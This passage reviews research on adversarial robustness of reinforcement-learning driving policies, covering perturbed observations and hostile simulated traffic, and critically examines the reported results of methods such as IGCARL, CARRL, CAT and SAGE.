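Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. (They are not the Zhang and Chen who studied corrupted data.) In a state-adversarial MDP, an adversary replaces the true state s with an altered state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually everything within ε of s in the maximum norm. The policy reacts to ŝ, but the traffic continues from s. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

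V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

This resembles the robust Bellman equation, but the minimum is taken over observations instead of transition models. The adversary can make the car act as it would in some nearby state, but it cannot change the driving conditions, for example by making the road slick. A policy that acts the same way in all nearby states therefore loses no reward to the attack.

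Finding the best policy is harder than in a robust MDP, because there may not be one. Suppose a short gap and a long gap look so similar that the adversary can swap them. The reward for going is −100 in the short gap and 10 in the long one, and the reward for waiting is 0 in both. A policy that goes only when it observes a long gap gets the worst result in both cases, because the adversary makes each gap look like the other. Always waiting guarantees the best result in the short gap and always going does so in the long one, but no policy guarantees both. Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a state-adversarial MDP can lack a policy that is best from every state, even if policies may choose actions at random. The designer then has to decide which situations matter most.

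### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an adversary can cost a given policy. The loss is at most α times the largest change in action probabilities, measured by total variation, that a permitted alteration can cause. Here

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · (largest absolute reward)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if alterations change the action probabilities by less than about 0.01.

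The theorem still suggested a useful training method, which is to penalise a policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. Suppose the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. The penalty is then the largest value of

(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

over all permitted ŝ. Finding that largest value is a problem in itself, because the slope is zero at ŝ = s and an ordinary gradient search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper bound with methods from network verification.

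The penalty was tested on simulated robots and Atari games. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy-gradient algorithm) had a return of 3,168 without attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Attacking the policy during half of its training steps, without the penalty, reduced its return without attack to 174. With the penalty, the return was 3,523 without attack and 1,403 under the strongest attack.

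In the same experiments, measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. On a two-legged robot, ordinary PPO kept 4,589 of its 4,620 points under an attack from earlier work, but only 914 under a new one designed by Zhang and colleagues. Testing with only the older attack would have made this policy look robust.

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that such penalties ignore how the environment responds to actions, which leaves policies exposed to stronger attacks. In traffic, braking at 6 m/s² instead of 5 is usually harmless, while a much smaller change may start a turn too early. Training against a learned adversary can address this, but they note that it takes extra samples and computation. They propose changing the input instead, for example by replacing each observation with the nearest entry in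 a learned list of typical ones. This often removes small alterations before they reach the policy. However, an observation near the border between two entries can still switch from one to the other, giving the policy a larger change than the adversary made. Their tests also used simulated robots, not cars.

### From simulated robots to traffic

Xiangkun He, Chen Lv and co-authors developed a series of adversarial training methods for driving. In *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a lane-changing policy to cope with worst-case changes to its observations. This method, OARL, became a baseline for later work.

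*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, *Engineering*, 2024) combines an adversary with fixed safety rules. The car can keep going, accelerate, brake, or change lane to the left or right. The adversary alters the car's observation to change the probabilities of these actions as much as possible. It also produces a probability distribution over the actions that lowers the expected return, and the paper uses this distribution to represent uncertain dynamics. The car and the adversary play a zero-sum game.

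The safety rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an Intel model that calculates the minimum safe distance between two cars from their speeds and braking limits. If the car ahead is closer than that, a "safety mask" sets the probability of accelerating to zero. The mask blocks lane changes in a similar way. The published algorithm also blocks braking when the car behind is too close, even if the car ahead is also too close. A tailgated car approaching a queue could then only keep its speed or change lanes.

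In SUMO, the masked policy had no collisions at any of three traffic densities, with or without attack. Under attack in medium traffic, collisions rose by 583 per cent for PPO and 6 per cent for OARL. The comparison policies appear to have driven without the mask, so the experiment does not separate the mask's effect from that of adversarial training. He and colleagues describe the mask's input only as the car's state, so it is unclear whether the mask received true or altered distances during the attacks. If it received true distances, it would be a safeguard that the adversary could not manipulate. The paper's subtitle includes the words "safety guarantees", but He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future research.

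*Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) presents DARRL (defence-aware robust reinforcement learning). The attacker alters observations to try to cause safety violations such as collisions, optimising each alteration only for the current moment. The defender maximises its return while keeping the effect of attacks on its actions and on its safety cost within set limits. Wang (2024) combined a broadly similar defence with a detector that predicts attacks and shows the reasons for its predictions.

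A later paper shows why a robustness test needs an attack that lowers the success rate of undefended policies. In *Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against disturbances of both observations and dynamics. At an intersection, its success rate fell from 98 to 88 per cent under attack, while PPO fell from 80 to 35 and SAC (soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm) from 95 to 14. On a motorway ramp, the new policy went from 88 to 87 per cent, but PPO stayed at 77 and SAC rose from 72 to 76. The ramp attack slowed SAC from 13.0 to 8.5 m/s but did not lower the success rate of either undefended policy, so the new policy's steady success rate there is weak evidence of its robustness.

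The attacked SAC policy crashed in 55 per cent of drives at the intersection and neither crashed nor succeeded in nearly a third. Its average speed dropped from 12.2 to 8.0 m/s. An attack can evidently lower a driving policy's reward considerably just by slowing the car.

### IGCARL's collision-seeking adversary

Fan and colleagues object to zero-sum training for this reason. Their reward for the driver is v/v_max at each decision, minus 1 for a collision, where v is the car's speed and v_max is 15 m/s. Suppose a left turn takes 20 decisions at 13 m/s, which earns 17.3 before discounting. A crash at the fifteenth decision cuts the total to 12.0, but holding the car at a standstill cuts it to 0, so a zero-sum adversary would choose the standstill over the crash.

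Their method, IGCARL (October 2025), uses a general-sum game, in which each player has its own reward. The adversary earns 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. It is itself a reinforcement learning policy, so it can learn to plan over several decisions. For instance, it can make the car accelerate slightly too much at each of five decisions, so that the car enters the junction just as the gap closes. One step of training works as follows:

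1. The adversary receives the true observation o and picks a target acceleration that it would like the car to use.
2. A gradient search looks for an altered observation o′, within ε of o, that brings the policy's acceleration close to the target.
3. The car acts on o′, and the simulator moves the traffic.
4. Driver and adversary receive their separate rewards and update their policies.

The driver must also satisfy two constraints. The first uses the adversary's critic, which estimates future collisions. When the driver receives true observations, the critic's estimate for its chosen actions must average at most 0.01. This is meant to keep the driver from learning behavior under attack that would be unsafe in normal traffic. The second limits the average squared difference between the accelerations for o and o′, also to 0.01. If acceleration is scaled to run from −1 to 1, this allows a typical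 change of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s².

A Lagrange multiplier turns each constraint into a price. The driver maximises

expected return − λ₁(C₁ − 0.01) − λ₂(C₂ − 0.01)

where C₁ and C₂ are the two constrained averages. After each update, a multiplier λ rises in proportion to the excess if the driver breaks the limit, and falls, though never below zero, if the driver stays within it:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.00005 (C − 0.01))

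These multipliers change slowly. Suppose C₂ stays at 0.04 throughout training, λ₂ starts at zero, and the algorithm updates it once per decision. The 3,000 training episodes have at most 30 decisions each, so λ₂ ends no higher than 0.135. The penalty for breaking the limit is then 0.004, while one decision at 13 m/s earns a reward of 0.87. Unless violations were much larger or the multipliers started well above zero, the constraints had little influence on the policy. Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with an example of a left turn, but they report no success rates for a version without that constraint.

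The IGCARL experiments also did not include a zero-sum version of the method. DARRL, the strongest baseline, already had an attacker that sought collisions, so IGCARL's advantage over it cannot show that a general-sum game is better than a zero-sum one. The argument for separate rewards is plausible, but a policy that trains only against collision-seeking attackers gets no practice against an attack that makes the car stop across the oncoming lane.

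### Results for IGCARL

Fan and colleagues tested the policies on an unprotected left turn in SUMO. The table gives the percentage of successful turns under their adversary. TD3 is another standard algorithm. SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to SAC, and FNI is a safety-oriented method modelled on fear in the brain.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
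| SAC | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 100.0 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100.0 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

The clearest result is that the undefended policies did much worse under attack. PPO succeeded every time without attack but only once in a hundred turns at ε = 0.05. Safety constraints alone did not help much, since SAC-Lag did worse than plain SAC at all three budgets.

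IGCARL's advantage is real but smaller than its abstract suggests. The abstract claims an improvement of at least 27.9 per cent over the best existing methods. That figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points (87.2 against 68.2). With 200 test drives per method, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. The claim holds only at the two larger budgets. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL, SAC and SAC-Lag.

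IGCARL and DARRL also did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03. A single policy could not do better at 0.05 against a perfect adversary, because every alteration within 0.03 is also within 0.05. If Fan and colleagues tested the same policy at both budgets, their adversary missed stronger attacks at 0.05, and the true worst-case success rate there is no higher than about 75 per cent. If they trained a separate policy for each budget, the one trained for 0.05 is probably also better at 0.03, so the table understates what the method can do. They do not say which they did.

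When it was not under attack, IGCARL completed all 200 turns. By the rule of three, its collision rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent per turn. At that rate, a car making ten such turns a day would crash about once a week.

Fan and colleagues also varied the traffic. They trained with a probability of 0.5 that a vehicle arrives in any given second and tested with probabilities printed as 0.03 and 0.07. Those figures would mean one vehicle every 33 or 14 seconds, much lighter traffic than in training, but they may be misprints for 0.3 and 0.7, the values in the team's next paper. At ε = 0.05, IGCARL led DARRL by about 10 points in these tests, roughly half its lead in the main experiment.

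### CARRL and sparse attacks

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe that danger in traffic is concentrated in a few moments. An adversary that disturbs every decision gives the policy little experience of normal driving, which they argue distorts what it learns. In their method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), the adversary can attack at most 5 of the 30 decisions in a drive.

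The adversary therefore has to learn when to attack as well as how. At each decision it receives the true observation, the car's intended action and the number of attacks it has left. One part of its network decides whether to attack, and another picks the target acceleration. The algorithm updates the second part only for decisions where the adversary attacked. At other decisions the target had no effect, so it would be wrong to attribute a later crash or success to it. As in IGCARL, only collisions earn a reward.

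Sparse attacks give the driving policy few examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as SAC store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the adversary uses all five attacks in a drive of 30 decisions, only a sixth of the stored records come from attacks, or about 11 in a sample of 64. CARRL keeps attacked and normal records in two buffers and draws 32 from each. An attacked record is then five times as likely to be drawn as a normal one, so the policy trains as if attacks were far more common than they are.

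The constraint on similar actions also applies only to attacked records. Wei and colleagues measure the change with KL divergence and limit its average to 0.1. If the average covered all 30 decisions, the 25 unattacked ones would contribute zero, and the five attacked ones could each reach 0.6 without breaking the limit. Even when averaged over only the attacked decisions, the limit is loose compared with what the earlier theorem from Zhang and colleagues requires. A divergence of 0.1 allows action probabilities to change by up to 0.22, but the theorem's bound is informative only for changes below about 0.01.

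Training alternates between the two players, so the driver keeps facing new attacks and can't just memorise one pattern. The table gives the percentage of successful left turns when the adversary may attack five times. The last column shows the average speed without attacks.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 12.97 |
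| SAC | 89.2 | 43.0 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 87.3 | 42.3 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 12.76 |
| SAC-Lag | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 12.68 |
| FNI | 100.0 | 43.7 | 23.3 | 12.7 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 100.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 | 10.98 |

Five attacks defeated PPO in more than 80 per cent of turns at ε = 0.03, which supports the premise that a few moments decide the outcome. CARRL leads by a wide margin at every budget, but its success rate drops by 34 points between ε = 0.05 and 0.07. The car observes vehicles up to 200 m away, so if the inputs are scaled by that range, ε = 0.07 corresponds to a 14 m error, the same as in the left-turn example at the start.

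Wei and colleagues claim that CARRL reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66 per cent in all cases. This figure is the drop in percentage points from 61.33 to 38.67 at ε = 0.07, which is a relative reduction of 37 per cent. The claim excludes driving without attack, where PPO, FNI and CARRL all had no collisions. The introduction also pairs CARRL's collision rate of 3.67 per cent with a 46.1 per cent reduction, but these figures come from different values of ε. The collision rate is from ε = 0.03, where the reduction is 28.2 points, and the 46.1-point reduction is from ε = 0.05.

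The stated number of trials does not match the table either. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs per method with 500 test drives each. Averages over those 2,500 drives would move in steps of 0.04 points, but several entries, including 96.33, 61.33 and 17.83, are not multiples of 0.04. They would fit three runs of 200 drives each. The number of drives affects what a perfect score means. With 500 collision-free drives, the rule of three puts the upper limit on a policy's collision rate at 0.6 per cent per turn, and with 200 it is again 1.5 per cent. Pooling drives from several training runs gives a tighter limit, but only on the average rate for those policies, and a manufacturer would install just one of them.

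### What the robustness costs in speed

Without attack, CARRL drove 15 per cent slower than PPO, so the same route takes 18 per cent longer. Wei and colleagues regard this as a reasonable trade-off for safety. IGCARL drove only 4 per cent slower than either PPO or SAC-Lag. Fan and colleagues report a 2.5 per cent reduction relative to SAC-Lag, but that figure matches a comparison of IGCARL's speed under attack at ε = 0.05 with SAC-Lag's speed without attack.

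The reward may explain why CARRL could drive slowly without losing much reward. Both methods give the driver a reward of v/v_max at each decision. If a drive ends when the car reaches its target lane, a slower car receives less reward per decision but makes more decisions, so the total before discounting depends only on the length of the route. With γ = 0.99 and a turn of about 20 decisions, driving 15 per cent slower reduces the discounted total by only about 2 per cent. A designer who cares about delays would need a different reward, and CARRL might then learn a faster and less robust policy.

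Slow driving might also partly explain CARRL's robustness. In CARRL's experiments at ε = 0.05 and 0.07, the three slowest policies under attack (CARRL, SAC-Lag and DARRL) are also the three most successful. The pattern does not hold in IGCARL's experiments, where at ε = 0.05 the two slowest policies, TD3 and SAC-Lag, succeeded in only about 5 per cent of turns. Average speeds under attack are hard to interpret because a crash ends the drive before the car has to slow down or wait. A better test would be to limit PPO to 11 m/s and expose it to the same attacks. If it did nearly as well as CARRL, developers could get most of the benefit from a lower speed limit.

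### Two sets of results for one left turn

IGCARL and CARRL both use an unprotected left turn in SUMO, with the same acceleration limits, normal traffic density and six baselines, but they report very different results for those baselines. Without attack, DARRL succeeded in 98.5 per cent of turns in IGCARL's experiments and 81.7 per cent in CARRL's. SAC succeeded in 100 per cent in IGCARL's and 89.2 per cent in CARRL's, while TD3 did better in CARRL's, with 87.3 per cent against 74.4. Differences in the settings may account for some of this. The papers use different training batch sizes, for example, and describe the surrounding traffic differently.

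At ε = 0.05, DARRL succeeded in 68.2 per cent of turns in a study where the adversary could disturb every decision, but in 42.2 per cent in a study where it could disturb five. More attacks should never help the driver, because an adversary allowed 30 can choose to use only five. Either the DARRL policies in the two studies differed in quality, or the adversary without a limit on attacks was weaker. Chance in training probably plays a part, since DARRL's success rate at ε = 0.05 had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs in CARRL's experiments.

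CARRL's score of 96.3 per cent at ε = 0.03 and IGCARL's 74.5 per cent therefore don't show that CARRL is better, because CARRL faced at most five attacks in that test, while IGCARL could face one at every decision. The obvious way to compare them is to test both policies against both adversaries. CARRL's main table does not include IGCARL, although the CARRL paper cites it and the two papers share four authors, including Fan.

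Of the three methods, only DARRL has results in these tables from people other than its developers. Fan and colleagues report that they implemented all their baselines themselves, and DARRL's scores depend on how well they and Wei's team reproduced it. The IGCARL and CARRL figures each come from the group that designed the method, the adversary and the test.

### Adversaries that the policy has not met

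IGCARL and CARRL had an advantage over the baselines because they trained against the same type of adversary used to test them. DARRL faced a new adversary in testing. A fair comparison would also test IGCARL and CARRL against DARRL's attacker, which neither paper does.

Fan and colleagues also tested two other disturbances, but they measured only how much the car's acceleration changed, not whether it crashed. One test shifted five observations in the direction that most affects the action, and the other added random noise. IGCARL's actions changed little in both. TD3 was the most stable baseline in the first test, although the learned adversary defeated it in about 95 per cent of turns. Fan and colleagues conclude that stability under small disturbances does not guarantee robustness. This also applies to IGCARL, so these tests are weak evidence that it would drive safely under a new attack.

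Wei and colleagues also tested CARRL without the limit of five attacks, letting the adversary disturb every decision. This is useful because real sensor faults are not limited to five decisions. Compared with a variant trained against constant attacks, CARRL had a 26.83 per cent lower collision rate and a 6.5 per cent lower success rate. If these are percentage points, like most of the paper's comparisons, then the share of drives that ran out of time, with neither a crash nor a completed turn, was about 33 points higher for CARRL. That may be an improvement if the car waits at the line, but not if it stops in the oncoming lane, and the collision rate does not distinguish between the two.

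CARRL also still outperformed the baselines when traffic was lighter or heavier than in training. In light traffic, with an arrival probability of 0.3, it was 26.5 to 41.5 points ahead of the best baseline. In heavy traffic, at 0.7, it succeeded in nearly all turns at ε = 0.03 and in more than half at ε = 0.07. The map and the type of adversary stayed the same, so these tests do not show whether the policy can handle a different junction or attack.

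The most informative test would keep the finished policy fixed, train new adversaries against it from several random starting points with different methods and objectives, and report the worst result. Zhang and colleagues came close to this on simulated robots with five attacks, one of which learned a new value function for each finished policy. They also trained at least 15 policies per task with PPO, because the results varied so much between runs. On the left turn, such a test would show whether IGCARL's 87 per cent at ε = 0.05 reflects a robust policy or an adversary that stopped improving too early.

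## Simulation experiments: hostile and erratic road users

A car with perfect sensors can still crash when another driver cuts in, brakes for no reason or speeds up towards a turning car. In the experiments below, the adversary usually controls that other driver. It changes the transition probabilities instead of the observations, so the aim is again to maximise return under the worst model in an uncertainty set, here a set of models of traffic behaviour.

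*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that training on recorded traffic, on gradually harder traffic and on adversarial traffic can use the same learning algorithm and differs mainly in how the developer selects the training scenes.

### An adversary with a reason to hold back

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) studied an early version of this game in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. A car had to keep or change lanes while the adversary altered the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum, or 0.6 m/s² and 4 degrees. The road had no other vehicles, and a "collision" in the results means that the car left the road.

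One study compared two training methods. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the policy and the adversary take turns training, each against the other's latest version. In neural fictitious self-play, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour, which makes it harder to specialise in beating only the latest version.

In a zero-sum game, the adversary nearly always used the largest disturbance available. Ma and colleagues found that some policies trained against it became too cautious, some failed so often early in training that they never recovered, and some learned to handle only the largest disturbances.

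Their solution was a semi-competitive game. The adversary still earns the negative of the policy's reward, but it also gets a bonus of 3 per step for each of its two disturbances that stays below the limit. Small disturbances are enough to harm a weak policy, so the adversary can do damage and still earn the bonus. As the policy improves, the adversary has to choose between the bonus and stronger disturbances.

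The published rewards suggest another reason this adversary was more useful. The policy can earn at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 for every step the car stays on the road. It earns at most 11 for forcing the car off the road, which ends the drive. Unless the adversary discounts the future heavily, it earns more by making the car drive badly for all 200 steps, which gives the policy more practice at recovering.

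Fictitious self-play with the bonus had no failures under heavy random disturbances or against an adversary trained to defeat it. When the car's steering response or axle distance changed, it was safer than ordinary reinforcement learning but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other robust methods did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on both safety and reward. Ma and colleagues trained only one network per method, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results suggest that training against a stronger adversary can produce a worse driver.

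### How CAT turns a recording into an attack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, applied adversarial training to realistic traffic. (Linrui Zhang, who led this work, is not the Zhang of the papers on corrupted data or altered observations.) CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. It starts from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic scenes that Waymo's vehicles recorded, and repeats five steps in the MetaDrive simulator:

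1. Pick a nine-second scene at random and keep its first second unchanged.
2. Retrieve the ego vehicle's last five drives through this scene, which indicate where the current policy is likely to go.
3. Ask DenseTNT, a network that predicts how vehicles move, for 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
4. Check every path for collisions with each of the five drives, and choose the path with the highest score.
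5. Replay the scene with the chosen path, let the ego vehicle drive, update its policy and store the new drive.

The score of a path is

p(path) × Σ p(drive) × 0.99ᵏ

where the sum covers the drives that the path would hit and k is the time step at which the vehicles first touch. Suppose the five drives are equally likely. Path A has a probability of 0.20 and hits one of them at step 30. Path B has a probability of only 0.05 but hits all five at step 40. A scores 0.20 × 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.030 and B scores 0.05 × 1 × 0.67 = 0.033, so the other vehicle takes path B.

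A path that misses all five drives scores zero, so any path that hits at least one ranks above it, however improbable. Realism therefore depends mostly on whether DenseTNT's 32 proposals are realistic.

The "closed loop" in the name is between training and attack, since each new attack targets the policy's recent behaviour. During a drive, the attacking vehicle follows a preset path and does not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the attacker passes in front of it, whereas a hostile driver would adjust. In self-play, copies of the policy control the other vehicles, so the traffic does react.

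CAT's main practical advantage is speed. An earlier generator, STRIVE, caused about as many crashes but needed 153 seconds per scene, compared with 3.3 for CAT. Generating scenes for 10,000 training drives would take nearly 18 days with STRIVE and about 9 hours with CAT.

### Fewer crashes, but still many

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with TD3 on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. "Attacked" scenes contain a new CAT attack computed against the policy under test. All figures are percentages.

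| Training traffic | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crash rate, ordinary scenes | Route completed, attacked scenes | Crash rate, attacked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.91 | 19.89 | 63.48 | 43.33 |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 62.42 | 15.61 | 56.68 | 30.31 |
| Attacks fixed before training | 68.89 | 17.15 | 63.48 | 36.96 |
| CAT, attacks updated during training | 72.47 | 13.43 | 67.62 | 28.15 |

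CAT cut the crash rate by about a third in both kinds of scene. Updating the attacks worked better than fixing them in advance, as one would expect if a policy learns to avoid particular attacks and then needs new ones. A route completion of 63.48 per cent with a spread of 1.46 appears twice in the results for the attacked scenes, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

The improvement in ordinary traffic is the more interesting result because CAT did not alter those scenes. But it amounts to only six or seven of the 100 test scenes, and a different sample could change it noticeably. The policy also still crashes very often, at a rate of 13.43 per cent over eight seconds, or about one crash per minute. These scenes were full of complex interactions, and part of the problem is probably log replay, in which other cars never brake for the ego vehicle. Even a standard rule-based driving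 program crashed in 34 per cent of the unaltered test scenes.

A second group, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), obtained similar results in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They trained their own policies in the same simulator, on scenes from the same dataset. In CAT's attacked scenes, training with CAT lowered the crash rate from 45.4 to 29.8 per cent, close to the original drop from 43.3 to 28.2. The baselines for the left-turn experiments in the previous section agreed much less closely.

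### Behaviour that no human shows

The main objection to adversarial traffic is that the adversary can cause collisions that are useless for training the policy. Nie and colleagues describe generators whose vehicles spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to hit the ego vehicle. A policy trained against such behaviour may learn to drive worse in order to avoid accidents that never happen.

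Their generator, SAGE, has an adjustable level of hostility. They start from one pretrained network that predicts vehicle paths and fine-tune two copies, one mainly for aggression and the other mainly for realism. Staying on the drivable part of the map is a strict condition, so any path that breaks it ranks below every path that meets it. To get traffic of intermediate hostility, SAGE averages the two networks' internal weights:

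θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_real + λ θ_adv

With λ = 0.5, a connection with weight 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other gets weight 0.4. Averaging works here because both networks started as copies of the same network and changed only moderately. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work. A developer can therefore choose how hostile the traffic is without retraining.

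The test used a car that always follows its recorded path. Traffic generated by SAGE hit this car in 16 per cent of scenes at the mildest setting, 50 per cent at the middle one and 76 per cent at the most hostile. Traffic generated by CAT hit it in 95 per cent of scenes but was much less realistic. CAT's penalty for unnatural behaviour was 8.9, compared with 1.4 for SAGE at its most hostile, and its penalty for crossing lines was 9.1, compared with 1.1 for SAGE.

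SAGE's penalties are low partly because its developers fine-tuned it to reduce a realism penalty. However, in a separate comparison with recorded traffic, SAGE's accelerations and speeds differed more from the recordings than CAT's did, although its changes of direction differed less. Nie and colleagues interpret the larger differences as rare but coherent behaviour. They may be right, but we cannot tell from a distance between distributions whether the driving is rare among humans or something no human would do.

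During training, SAGE gradually makes attacks more hostile and more frequent. Nie and colleagues then tested each policy against attacks from all three generators. The work on altered observations lacks this kind of cross-test. The table gives crash rates in per cent.

| Training traffic | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4 | 46.1 | 44 |
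| Rule-based attacks | 34.8 | 29.3 | 33 |
| CAT | 29.8 | 38.9 | 37 |
| SAGE | 30.7 | 33.4 | 31 |

Each policy had the lowest crash rate of the four against the type of attack it had trained on. CAT training reduced crashes by 16 points against CAT attacks but only 7 points against the other two. SAGE training reduced them by 13 to 15 points against all three, so it helped more against unfamiliar attacks. The exact ranking is less certain, since most of the rates have a spread of 2 to 5 points.

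*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) creates dangerous situations by changing how a scene begins instead of how the simulated drivers behave. For example, a simulator could start the scene with a normally driven car hidden behind a parked van. That car's driver then behaves plausibly, although the starting arrangement may be improbable.

### Collisions that nobody could avoid

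Realistic behaviour by another driver can still make a collision unavoidable for the ego vehicle. Suppose a car alongside, 1 m away in the next lane, suddenly swerves across at 2 m/s, as happens when drivers are distracted. The cars touch after half a second. Braking at 8 m/s² for that time leaves the ego vehicle only 1 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which is not enough to get clear.

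Such a scene teaches a policy almost nothing about what to do in an emergency, because every action after the swerve ends in the same penalty. The policy can only learn to change what it does before the swerve. If it never lets another car drive beside it, it avoids the collision, but it also becomes too timid for normal traffic. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) give this lack of useful feedback as a reason adversarial training can produce over-cautious policies.

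AlignADV, a method by Mei and colleagues, tests whether each altered scene is solvable by having a rule-based expert with perfect perception and precise control drive through it. The scene counts as solvable if the expert has no collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route. Mei and colleagues then fine-tune the path generator with direct preference optimisation, a technique from language-model training that makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. Here the preferred outputs are the paths that leave the scene solvable.

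This reduced unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The danger stayed almost the same, as the average minimum time to collision (the time until two vehicles would touch if they carried on as they were) changed only from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds.

The starting figure of 96 per cent probably makes older generators look better than they are. The counts match 32 candidate paths for each of the study's 480 scenes, or 15,360 in total, most of which nobody would use for an attack. A method like CAT picks the candidate most likely to cause a collision, so unavoidable collisions are probably more common among its chosen paths. The total also appears to include the scenes used for fine-tuning, so the final figure may be too favourable.

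The expert is also an imperfect judge of which scenes are solvable. It uses the true future positions of the other vehicles, so "solvable" means solvable for a driver who knows what is about to happen. A real car has to recognise the danger first, and 0.58 seconds is less than the one-second delay assumed in the earlier braking example. But the rule-based expert may crash where a better driver would escape, which would teach AlignADV to avoid hard but solvable scenes that the policy should practise.

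AlignADV also tries to match training scenes to the policy's current ability. It records the policy's actions in 149 standard situations and uses this record and information about each scene to predict the probability p that the policy will succeed there. The chance of picking a scene for training is proportional to 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 30 per cent is picked seven times as often as one at 90 per cent.

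This rule would work badly without the solvability check. Suppose 4 per cent of scenes are unsolvable and the policy succeeds in 90 per cent of drives through the rest. The unsolvable scenes have weight 1 and the others 0.1, so 29 per cent of training is spent on unsolvable scenes. If 0.13 per cent of scenes are unsolvable, they take up 1.3 per cent of training.

A separate schedule gradually increases the difficulty by raising the probability that a drive contains a newly generated attack from zero to 90 per cent halfway through training. Mei and colleagues report that the whole method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the baselines, had fewer collisions and completed more of the route in both normal and adversarial traffic. SAGE and AlignADV come from largely the same team, so a test by another group would be particularly useful.

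### Adversarial traffic for camera-based models

The simulators used for CAT and its successors do not produce realistic camera images, so they are of limited use for testing end-to-end models trained on real images. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, December 2025) connects adversarial traffic to an image generator. MetaDrive moves the vehicles, and the generator turns their positions and the lane markings into realistic street images. The model under test plans a path from these images, MetaDrive carries it out, and the cycle repeats twice per simulated second.

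Each test has two rounds. In the first, the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths while the platform logs where the model drives. The platform then chooses an attacking path from 32 predictions, much as CAT does but with an added penalty for jerky movement. In the second round, one vehicle follows that path.

Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two well-known end-to-end models, on 500 recorded traffic segments. With adversarial traffic, the share of segments that UniAD completed fell from 87 to 40 per cent, and VAD's fell from 81 to 41. Their overall driving scores dropped by 48 and 45 per cent.

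Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic rather than to poor images. The tests without attacks support this, because both models completed most segments using images from the same generator. But the generated images make perception harder. In a separate check, UniAD's object-detection score was 18.5 on generated images and 37.9 on the originals. An attacking vehicle in an unusual position might be especially hard to recognise in a generated image, and the resulting error would look like a planning failure.

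The platform's scoring also does not test whether a collision was avoidable. Some of the lost segments may have been impossible to complete, so the drop in completed segments does not directly measure how badly the models planned. Adding an expert driver like the one in AlignADV would help separate unavoidable failures from poor planning. The platform only evaluates models, so it does not show whether training on these images would make them safer.

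### Caution in ordinary traffic

Training on crude attacks made policies over-cautious. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the policy trained on rule-based attacks completed only 62 per cent of its route in ordinary scenes, compared with 73 per cent for the policy trained on recorded traffic, even though it crashed less often.

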